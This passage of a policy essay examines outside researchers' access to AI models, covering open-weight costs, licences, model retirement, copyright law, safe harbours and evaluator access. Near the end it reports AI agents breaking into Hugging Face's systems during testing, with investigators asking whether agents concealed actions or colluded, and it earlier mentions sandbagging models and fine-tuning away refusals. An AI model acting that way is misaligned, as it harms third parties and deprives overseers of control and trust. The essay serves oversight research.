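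The previous generation of the 512-gigabyte Mac Studio started at $9,499, according to Engadget's *You can turn a cluster of Macs into an AI supercomputer*, so two would cost about $19,000 and four about $38,000. Many university groups could afford this, but most students couldn't.

A compressed copy is also not quite the model Meta released. The software company Unsloth offers a compressed version, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, which saves researchers the work of making one. Researchers who use it are studying Unsloth's conversion of Meta's model and should say so when they publish.

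Training a model takes far more memory than running it. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per trained weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that guide the next step. Training all 816 billion weights would therefore take about 13,000 gigabytes, the memory of 26 Mac Studios, not counting activations.

Low-rank fine-tuning needs much less memory. If it trained 0.39% as many numbers as the whole model contains, it would train about 3.2 billion numbers and need 51 gigabytes for them. Adding the frozen weights at one byte each brings the total to 867 gigabytes, which in theory fits in two machines. In practice, the activations for long texts may not fit in the remaining space, and training on desktop computers would be slow.

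Software is less of an obstacle. PyTorch added support for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open, from examples or by reinforcement learning, on the day the model was released. People without suitable hardware can rent it. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) describes a service that lets customers fine-tune open-weight models without managing any machines. The largest of the 12 was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, about a seventh the size of Muse Spark Open.

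Renting means the researcher is again using someone else's servers. Unlike with OpenAI's service, though, the researcher can take the same weights to another company if Amazon drops gpt-oss-120b.

In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla used to identify obstacles to open models, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs, the most common problem, while 18% had difficulty fine-tuning or customising a model and 12% had no major challenges. Developers' needs differ from those of researchers, and many developers can use much smaller models. Apple ran the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8 at full precision on one Mac Studio, using at most 68 gigabytes of memory even with long texts. So many people can modify models, but mainly models well below the frontier.

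### What the Muse Model License permits

Meta attached a new licence to Muse Spark Open, with conditions that Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, summarises:

- Developers pay nothing to adapt the model or include it in their own software.
- A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once it has passed $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months.
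- Products built on the model must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open".
- Military and critical infrastructure uses are forbidden.

Riley reports no ban in Meta's licence on testing the model or publishing the results. For most academic work, the licence is therefore much less restrictive than Adobe's current terms, which forbid customers to use Adobe products to test AI systems.

The hosting condition may still affect researchers indirectly. Those without the hardware to run the model have to rent access, and any large hosting company they rent from needs an agreement with Meta. If Meta refused to make an agreement with a company, researchers could look for a smaller host or run the model themselves on rented machines, though this would take more work.

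The ban on using the model in critical infrastructure could affect an engineer who wants to adapt it for an electricity company. But to stop the project, Meta would have to find out about it and enforce its licence, because it can't switch off the engineer's copy.

Meta has released a smaller related model, Muse Glimmer, on looser terms. It has 30 billion weights and came out in August under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. That licence has no revenue threshold or list of forbidden industries. Glimmer is therefore easier to adapt, both legally and technically, but studying it gives only limited evidence about the larger model.

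### What research loses when a developer retires a model

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI told users of Codex, its model for writing code, that it would shut the model down three days later. It recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo as a replacement, which it has since scheduled for retirement too. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan counted about a hundred papers that had used Codex. After protests, OpenAI said that researchers could keep using Codex through a special access programme.

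OpenAI now usually gives much longer notice. The dates in OpenAI's *Deprecations* and its current schedule also show how long particular versions last.

| Version | Dated | Shutdown | Approximate lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First GPT-4 | March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 36 months | 6 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 22 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
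| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 months | 6 months |

If a research group had started studying GPT-5 on the day it came out, taken a year to finish and spent six months in peer review, its paper would have appeared after the shutdown, when no reader could rerun the experiments.

Researchers can save a model's answers and reanalyse them later, but they can't ask it new questions once it no longer runs. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in the same month as the o1 version in the table. If someone invents a better test for evaluation awareness next year, they can try it on Llama 3.3 70B but not on o1, so they may never learn whether o1 had the same problem.

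Retiring a model also makes it harder to measure how later models differ from it. OpenAI advises customers to send the same requests to the old and new models and compare the results before switching. Researchers can do this too, but only before the shutdown and with the tests available by then. The official successor can also change in the meantime. OpenAI first recommended replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol.

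Some replacement models work differently from the originals. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI was due to shut down davinci-002 and babbage-002, which continue raw text instead of answering in a chat, and it recommended chat models in their place. Raw text completion was the most successful technique in *AuditBench*, so losing it may affect auditors more than ordinary customers.

OpenAI may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, and it advises against building important business systems on them. But these models can be especially interesting to safety researchers, because they often give outsiders their first chance to test a new ability.

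A developer can keep an old model available if someone pays enough. OpenAI tells customers that they may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date by contacting its sales team. A bank with an important system to migrate may find this worthwhile, but a university group that wants to repeat one experiment probably can't afford it.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. One of its reasons was that retiring models restricts research on them. A future audit of a retired Claude model should therefore remain technically possible, but the commitment doesn't entitle any outsider to conduct one.

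Researchers who have downloaded a model don't need such a promise. They still have to store the file and maintain software that can run it. A neglected copy could become as inconvenient to use as InDesign CS6 on a new Mac. But many people can keep copies of the same weights, so the model's survival doesn't depend on one owner. Customers of a retired cloud model keep only the answers they saved, whereas Adobe's subscribers still had the program files for the versions it withdrew in 2019.

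### The safety case for keeping weights closed

Control over a hosted model lets a developer fix it for everyone at once. If someone finds a way around the model's refusals, the developer can retrain the model or add a filter the same day. It can also check requests for signs of misuse and close the accounts involved. If the danger is serious enough, it can withdraw the model, as happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. These updates can make an earlier audit out of date, but few people would want a developer to leave a known flaw in place to keep research reproducible.

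None of this works on copies that other people hold, and they can run those copies without the original product's filters and monitoring.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training to address this problem, making the model more robust as what PyTorch calls "a standalone model without system guardrails". Meta reports strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured, but testing the released model can't show how it will behave after someone fine-tunes it to remove those safeguards. Safety training often teaches a model to refuse a request without erasing the knowledge needed to answer it. Further training can then bring the answers back, as it did with the hidden abilities of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models, so the access that makes such audits possible also makes misuse easier.

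Developers can make safeguards harder to remove by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data were far harder to teach the missing material than models with conventional safeguards. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering reduces the risk of releasing weights but doesn't eliminate it.

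Fine-tuning through a developer's service carries some of the same risk. Researchers showed in 2023 that training through OpenAI's service could weaken a model's refusals, sometimes even when the training examples were harmless. The developer can at least test the new version and refuse to run it, which it can't do with a copy on someone else's computer.

Companies rarely keep weights closed for safety alone. Kitson reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, cited security and performance as reasons Meta generally doesn't release its most advanced technology. Meta would have a commercial reason to keep Muse Wonder's weights closed even if the model were harmless. The security concern may still be valid, but outsiders can't tell how much it influences Meta's decision.

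The safety case for withholding a model's weights is strongest for new models with abilities that no downloadable model has. It weakens as open models catch up, since withholding an old model prevents little harm if people can download a better one. Safety is also not a general reason to shut researchers out of retired models, because a developer can keep the weights private and still run them for a small number of people. The remaining objection is mostly the cost of servers and staff, which a developer could price.

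## What does the law let the holder of a copy do that a subscriber cannot?

A developer that keeps a retired model's weights decides whether anyone may study it. Makers of ordinary software have less control, because copyright law gives people with a lawful copy of a program certain rights to run, examine and sometimes repair it. In Europe, some of these rights can't be taken away by contract.

Most of these rights don't depend on owning the copy. Creative Cloud subscribers are entitled to use the copies on their computers, so they keep many of the rights that buyers of Creative Suite had. Customers of a cloud-only model have no copy, so they can't exercise these rights.

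### Studying and repairing software in Europe

The European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009), usually called the Software Directive, requires the copyright holder's permission to copy, translate or alter a program. Even running a program usually copies it into the computer's memory. The directive makes exceptions to this rule.

Under Article 5(3), anyone with the right to use a copy may observe, study or test how the program functions to work out the ideas and principles behind it, provided they do so while loading, running or storing the program in ways they are already entitled to. Article 8 voids any contract term that contradicts this right. So although Adobe's terms forbid attempts to discover its software's underlying algorithms, a subscriber in Paris can run test images through an installed Photoshop filter to work out what it does.

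The EU's top court applied this exception in *SAS Institute v World Programming* in 2012. World Programming had licensed a program from SAS and studied its behaviour to write a competing program. The court held that a licensee may do this as long as it doesn't infringe the program's copyright, for example by copying the code.

The rules are stricter for disassembling a program, because this involves copying and translating the code. Article 6 permits it only when it is indispensable for making an independently created program work with others. The information needed for this must not already be readily available, and the person may examine only the necessary parts of the program. They may share what they learn only for the same purpose. Article 6 therefore doesn't cover a researcher who disassembles two versions of Photoshop to find out what Adobe changed and publish the answer.

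Correcting errors is a separate ground for decompiling a program. Lexgo's *Court of Justice of the European Union allows reverse engineering* describes a case in which Selor, the Belgian government's recruitment agency, decompiled part of an application that Top System had written for it, in order to disable a function that was causing trouble. Top System argued that this infringed its rights. The Court of Justice ruled in October 2021 that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, including by disabling a function, without meeting the conditions in Article 6. IPPT's *The lawful purchaser of a computer program may decompile that program* (2022) lists the limits. The purchaser may decompile only as much as the correction requires, may not use the result for anything else, and must respect any conditions in the contract.

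The court was interpreting the 1991 directive, but the current one keeps the relevant wording, according to Cuatrecasas' *Decompilation of software for error correction* (2021). A contract can't rule out error correction altogether, but it can regulate how it happens, for instance by requiring the customer to let the developer fix the error. The right to correct errors is therefore weaker than the right to observe and test. Selor was using the software under a licence, so a Creative Cloud subscriber could probably claim the right too.

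### Selling a copy on

Researchers sometimes need an old version that the developer no longer supplies. If the law allows resale, they can buy a second-hand copy without asking the developer.

In *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a customer who paid a fee reflecting the value of a copy of software, and could use the copy for an unlimited period, had bought it. UsedSoft, a German company, had bought surplus licences from Oracle's customers and sold them on, although Oracle's contracts described the licences as non-transferable. Oracle argued that it had never sold any software, because it let customers download a copy for free and charged them for a licence to use it. The court treated the download and the licence as one transaction, because the download was pointless without the licence. It reasoned that if it ruled otherwise, suppliers could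 avoid the rules on resale by calling every sale a licence.

After the first sale, Oracle could no longer oppose resale of the copy, even if its contract prohibited it. But a customer who resold a copy had to make their own unusable, and a customer whose licence covered more users than they needed could not sell the surplus separately. The court also held that the right to resell did not extend to service contracts, such as maintenance.

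The ruling protects someone who bought CS6 in the EU but not a Creative Cloud subscriber, who pays to use the software for a limited period. The directive calls this rental, and the copyright holder keeps control of it. The law firm Reed Smith (2012) suggested in the month of the ruling that software companies might now prefer time-limited licences. Adobe launched Creative Cloud in April 2012, before the ruling, and announced the end of perpetual licences for new versions ten months after it. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the ruling caused the change.

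### Owners and licensees in the United States

An American court had reached the opposite result two years earlier in a similar case. Timothy Vernor bought used copies of the design program AutoCAD and resold them on eBay. Four came from an architecture firm that had upgraded to a newer version for $495 per copy, instead of $3,750 for a new licence. The firm had agreed to destroy the old copies but sold them to Vernor, with the activation codes handwritten on the box.

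The Ninth Circuit, in *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), held that Autodesk's customers were licensees and not owners. (The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for the western states, including California, where Adobe is based.) It considered whether the copyright holder:

1. states that the user is getting a licence,
2. significantly restricts the user's ability to transfer the software, and
3. imposes notable restrictions on use.

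Autodesk's contract did all of these, so the firm had no right to sell its copies and Vernor had no right to resell them. Licensee status also ruled out a second defence, under section 117 of the Copyright Act, which lets the owner of a copy of a program copy or adapt it if that is an essential step in using the program on a machine. The owner may also keep a backup.

A licensee instead gets permission to install and run a program from the licence, and that is usually enough for ordinary use. The difference matters when someone wants to do something the licence forbids, such as fixing a bug. In *Krause v. Titleserv* (2005), the federal appeals court in New York found that a company owned its copies of programs it had paid a consultant to write, even without formal title, and could modify them. The court looked at who had the practical benefits of ownership, including the right to keep the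 copy forever.

It is therefore unclear whether someone who bought CS6 in a box owns their copy under American law. Adobe called the transaction a licence and restricted how buyers could use the software, but unlike Autodesk, it let most retail buyers pass their copy on. In 2015 Adobe lost a Ninth Circuit case against a reseller, Joshua Christenson, because it failed to produce the licence agreements it said covered the copies he had sold. A Creative Cloud subscriber is almost certainly a licensee under either court's approach, since Adobe can end their right to use the copy.

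### Reverse engineering and digital locks

American law accepts more reasons for taking a program apart. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade wanted to make games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence. It bought a console and three game cartridges, disassembled the games' machine code into readable form, and compared the printouts to find out what the console required. It then wrote its own games. The Ninth Circuit held that the disassembly was fair use because it was the only way to reach the unprotected ideas and functions in the code, and Accolade had a legitimate reason to seek them.

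A researcher looking for bias or security flaws could argue that this is also a legitimate reason, though neither purpose is enough under Article 6 in the EU. But American courts have also let contracts override fair use. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), another appeals court enforced a licence term that banned reverse engineering, even though copyright law might have allowed the reverse engineering. So an American researcher may have more freedom under copyright law but lose it by accepting the licence, while a European researcher has narrower rights that Adobe can't remove by contract.

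A second American law, section 1201 of the copyright statute, restricts what people can do with their own copies. Congress added it in 1998, as the Library of Congress explains in the preamble to its 2024 rule on exemptions. It generally forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, even for a purpose that doesn't infringe copyright. A CS6 owner who patches the program to skip online activation may therefore be breaking the law.

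Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One covers good-faith security research, either on a device the researcher has lawfully acquired or on a computer whose owner or operator has given permission. This exemption works well for software on a researcher's own laptop, but using it to study a model on OpenAI's servers would require OpenAI's permission.

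#### The petition for AI research

A petition by Jonathan Weiss in the 2024 round would have extended this protection to AI research. He asked for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study their biases, and to share the findings and methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Supporters wanted the exemption to cover "trustworthiness" research more broadly, including research on output that is sexually explicit or infringes copyright. The NTIA, the federal agency the Copyright Office must consult, supported enabling such research. Opponents replied that the petitioners had not shown that the conduct would be non-infringing.

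The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she found that the harms researchers described came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than from section 1201. She accepted that the research mattered, but suggested that Congress or another agency might be better suited to address it.

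The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argues that the reasoning was good news, because the Office also clarified that common AI research techniques don't by themselves violate section 1201. That removes one legal worry, but the Register's analysis also means an exemption would have achieved little. Researchers could have broken a digital lock without liability under section 1201, but companies could still have closed the researchers' accounts.

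The next round is under way. On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office said it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). It grouped the contested and new proposals into ten classes. The first comments are due on 7 December 2026 and the last on 22 March 2027. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

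*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, mentions proposals on captioning, smart televisions, video games and repair, but none on testing AI models. It also quotes the Office as confirming that an existing exemption lets researchers at non-profit institutions break digital locks to compile training data for AI. American regulators have therefore approved breaking digital locks to build an AI model for research, within limits, after refusing an exemption for testing one.

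### Are weights a computer program?

All of these rules were written for ordinary programs, and it is unsettled whether they apply to a file of weights.

American copyright law defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions used in a computer to bring about a certain result. The code that runs a model fits this definition, but the weights are numbers that the code reads, so they may not. They arguably act as instructions, because they determine how the model responds and the code is useless without them. But the numbers in a photograph file also determine what appears on the screen, and a photograph isn't a program. The EU directive covers programs "in any form" but doesn't define "program".

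Copyright may not protect weights at all. The directive requires a program to be its author's own intellectual creation, and an American appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author, but training sets the weights automatically. A developer could reply that people chose the data, the design and the training method, much as a photographer chooses the subject and the lens even though the camera records light automatically. This reply is weaker for weights because the developer can't foresee what any particular weight will be.

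A researcher who has downloaded a model could be in three different positions, depending on the answer:

- If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the researcher can copy and alter them without permission under copyright law. The licence may still bind people who accepted it as a contract, but perhaps not someone who got the file from a friend.
- If copyright protects them as a program, a European researcher gets the right to observe and test them, which no licence can remove. Recording a model's activations while it runs seems to fit Article 5(3) very well. Fine-tuning alters the weights, so it would need permission unless it corrected an error. Removing a model's refusals probably wouldn't count, since the developer put them there on purpose.
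- If copyright protects them as some other kind of work, the developer can enforce its licence and the researcher can't rely on the Software Directive. This is the worst outcome for research.

This question has mattered little in practice so far because most open-weight licences already permit study and modification. It would matter more if developers added restrictions like the one in Meta's Llama 2 licence, which barred people from using the model or its output to improve any other large language model.

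The court in *UsedSoft* also required a fee that reflected the copy's value, so someone who downloads a model for free may not have "bought" it. Their right to pass it on then depends on the licence. The MIT licence for GLM 5.2 allows redistribution.

Developers of cloud-only models can protect their weights as trade secrets, without relying on copyright, for as long as the weights stay secret. Prosecutors can also charge anyone who breaks into the servers to copy them. Trade secret law in the EU and the United States generally allows people to learn a secret by examining a product they lawfully possess, but a customer who only receives a model's answers doesn't possess its weights.

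### The rights in four cases

The table shows how these rights apply to Adobe's software and to AI models. The Creative Cloud column covers only the software installed on the customer's computer, because Photoshop's server-based features belong in the last column.

| Right | Boxed CS6 | Installed Creative Cloud software | Downloaded weights | Cloud-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe and test it in use (EU) | Yes, whatever the contract says | Yes, while subscribed | Yes, if weights are a program (unsettled) | Unsettled, and limited to outputs |
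| Decompile it to correct errors (EU) | Yes, subject to conditions in the contract | Probably, while subscribed | Unsettled, but the licence usually allows changes | No copy to correct |
| Decompile it to make other programs work with it (EU) | Yes, if indispensable | Yes, if indispensable, while subscribed | Unsettled, and rarely needed | No copy to decompile |
| Resell the copy (EU) | Yes | No | Unsettled if the weights were free, but the licence may allow sharing | No copy to sell |
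| Use an owner's rights to resell, adapt and back up (US) | Unsettled | Almost certainly not | Unsettled, and dependent on the licence | No copy to own |
| Take it apart as fair use (US) | Possibly, unless the contract forbids it | Possibly, unless the contract forbids it | Possibly, but rarely needed | No copy to take apart |
| Bypass a lock for security research (US) | Yes, within the exemption | Yes, within the exemption | Usually no lock | Only with the operator's permission |

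Customers who moved from CS6 to Creative Cloud clearly lost the right to resell their copy in Europe and any claim to own it in America, but their rights to study the software hardly changed. Someone who switches from a downloaded model to a cloud-only one loses nearly every right in the table, because the developer never hands over a copy.

The first entry in the last column is unsettled because Article 5(3) applies to a person with the right to use "a copy" of a program. A cloud customer could argue that they are using the copy on the server. The developer would reply that it runs the program and sells the customer the answers. Even if the customer won, they would gain the right to study the answers they already receive, but not to see the weights.

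This problem is older than chatbots. On the day of the *Vernor* decision, a lawyer asked in a blog post, Internet Cases' *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), whether the ruling mattered in an age of cloud computing.

### Terms of service, suspension and computer-misuse law

The developer's terms of service mainly determine what a cloud customer may do. OpenAI's terms in early 2024, for example, forbade customers to try to discover the underlying components of its models, bypass safety measures, or use the output to develop competing models. An auditor who tests whether users can get around a model's refusals is trying to bypass a safety measure, which breaches a term like this.

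The developer can enforce its terms by closing a subscriber's account, without having to sue. In late 2023 Reid Southen, a film concept artist, found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him. He opened two more accounts to finish the work, and it banned those too, as he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024. Southen already had enough images to publish, but a researcher banned in the middle of a long study might not have enough data.

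Researchers have also worried that breaking a website's terms might be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Two rulings have reduced this risk. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics planned to test job sites' algorithms for discrimination by creating fake profiles, and a federal court held that merely violating the sites' terms would not be a crime under the act. The next year, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to access. In the EU, a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems likewise advises against criminal liability based only on a breach of terms of service.

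Researchers still face some legal risk after a company has explicitly withdrawn permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit found that a company broke the hacking law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A banned researcher who opens a new account, as Southen did, is in a weaker legal position than one who only breached the terms. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. However, that policy is about security flaws, so it may not cover tests for bias, and it doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

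### The proposal for a safe harbour

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who do good-faith research in the public interest and follow established practices for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under the technical safe harbour, it would protect such research from account termination. Southen's case shows why the second promise is needed, since Midjourney stopped him without going to court.

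Both commitments depend on who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic already offered some legal protection, but granted it "at the sole discretion" of the company. Longpre and colleagues thought changing this was the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. Their worry is reasonable, because a company embarrassed by a study has an interest in deciding that it wasn't done in good faith. The companies have a reasonable worry too, since someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. The proposal tries to address this by requiring researchers to follow disclosure rules, but an outside body would probably still have to judge the difficult cases.

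Longpre also took part in the Copyright Office's hearing on the AI exemption that April, as did Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4*, 2024).

AI companies responded mostly by paying for particular kinds of testing. In August 2024, for example, Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for finding a way past its safeguards that worked across many dangerous topics. Such an offer gives participants clear permission, but the company chooses the topic and who can take part. In March 2025, Longpre and a larger group were still calling for legal safe harbours, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*.

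HackerOne published a standard Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised and not to take legal action over such testing. Adoption is voluntary, as it was under the original proposal, so researchers still have to check each company's policy before testing its model.

If a company adopts both safe harbours in full, researchers can send prompts without fearing a lawsuit or a ban, but they gain no new technical access and still have no copy of the model.

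## Who gets to check cloud-only models now, and who sets the terms?

The outsiders with the deepest access to a cloud-only model are invited by its developer, which usually also decides how long they have, what they may examine and what they may publish. Deeper access tends to come with stricter conditions, so the outsiders who have it are often the least free to discuss the model.

### Four groups with different access

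Ordinary subscribers can test whatever the developer sells without a special agreement. Most outside assessments of AI models rely on public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage and colleagues. But as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a product's safeguards can hide what the model can do, and request limits can leave testers with too few answers for reliable statistics. Tests of a released model also come too late to affect the decision to release it.

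Approved researchers get extra access for particular purposes. For example, OpenAI offered academics continued access to Codex in 2023, and Anthropic has invited researchers to attack its safeguards for pay. Researchers have to apply or wait for an invitation.

Contracted evaluators work under a written agreement, often before release, though not always for money. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer) and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks. METR could therefore test a much less restricted model than a subscriber could, but only through an API, without access to the weights. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff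 had to review and approve its post.

Evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish work done before a model's release, according to *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. They could publish freely about a released model if they had tested it independently.

Other arrangements leave evaluators more freedom. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose that evidence, but they had no editorial control over the report.

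Government institutes, the fourth group, have more expertise and political weight than most outsiders, but developers have still limited what they could test. The UK's AI Security Institute had not been able to properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards when OpenAI released the model, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer. The institute had tested the model in other ways, so Transformer goes a little too far in concluding that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. But results for an earlier set of safeguards may not apply to the one that customers get.

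Developers can also withdraw from these arrangements. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the British institute would not get new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The exclusion did not last, at least at OpenAI. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which the institute published on 1 December, gives results for two newer OpenAI models, both tested with their safeguards off. This kind of access lets an institute find out things that no subscriber can, but it can't count on getting the same access for the next model.

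The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The White House also negotiates with AI companies and promotes American AI abroad, so it has its own interest in what the centre finds. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of both political and commercial influence, and political influence may be the harder of the two for a government institute to avoid.

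### Days instead of weeks

Charnock and colleagues surveyed public reports by developers and evaluators to see what access outsiders get in practice. They found that evaluators often had only black-box access, little technical information they could verify, and days rather than weeks to test a model. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in September 2025.

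The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days (four working weeks) as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators mostly have to use existing benchmarks and standard attacks. They usually lack the time to design a test for the specific model, or to find out whether a failed test reflects the model's limits or a bug in their own software. A short evaluation is therefore better at finding obvious dangers than at ruling out less obvious ones.

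Black-box access can still give an evaluator much more than a customer's account does. For Charnock and colleagues, it includes early versions of the model saved during training, versions the developer has not trained to refuse requests, and the option to switch off filters. The benefit of each deeper level of access depends on the question the evaluator is asking, as the experiments with hidden behaviours and lies showed.

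Information about the model matters too, and developers can supply it in a form that outsiders can't check. In one evaluation, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR would have learned more from the results themselves, including whether OpenAI had run the right tests.

The European code requires "appropriate" access but does not spell out what this means. It says that appropriate may mean best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to three levels:

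- **Best practice** is black-box access with minimal information. This might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
- **The state of the art** is grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors.
- **More innovative methods** means white-box access with comprehensive information, for example when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

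This is their interpretation, and regulators may not share it. If regulators do, a developer could meet the lowest standard by giving evaluators more time with roughly the kind of access they already get.

Developers have reasons for keeping evaluations short. Someone has to supervise the evaluators, and waiting for them can delay a release. The model may also change during a 20-day evaluation, so the evaluators end up testing a different version from the one customers get. An evaluator who works for several companies might also carry one company's methods to another, even without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and a staff member who coordinates the visit. Developers have already handled some of these problems when voluntarily giving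 outsiders access.

### Private contracts and a shortage of standards

Time limits are one example of developers' influence over outside assessments. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers share non-public information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. These contracts have few accepted standards, and developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is made public. A reader of a favourable report often can't tell whether the evaluators found no problems, checked only a few things, or had to leave something out.

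The proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* is to label audits by how far they rely on the company's word. It has four levels:

- At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the peak of current practice.
- The second involves more non-public information and looks at the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
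- The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

So even the best current audits depend partly on the honesty of the company being audited. A label would show readers how much trust a report requires, but it would not remove the need for that trust.

There are also too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues want their number to grow quickly, and propose accreditation and a supervisory body like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit if developers had to buy more audits. Their description of current practice is still credible, because they know the contracts first-hand and have something to lose by criticising their clients.

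### The METR and Redwood investigation

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models on a cybersecurity benchmark, AI agents broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study what the agents had done and why. The investigation is one of the most detailed outside studies of AI behaviour so far, and its terms are public.

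METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, lists its conditions in unusual detail. The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was working under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July, but OpenAI invited them back for two days on 5 August and two more on 15 August.

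The parties had agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack, and were they in use inside OpenAI or only for testing?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order did they happen?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did this change?
5. Did the agents take steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did different copies of the models work together?
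7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the behaviour?

The first six resemble questions that METR had proposed in July for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh. METR had also proposed asking whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour, but these questions were out of scope. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

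OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The transcripts supported its statement that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. But in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI described related behaviour in training since May and a compromise of its own systems that continued after 13 July, neither of which the investigators could examine.

#### What the investigators could see

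The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided it several times.

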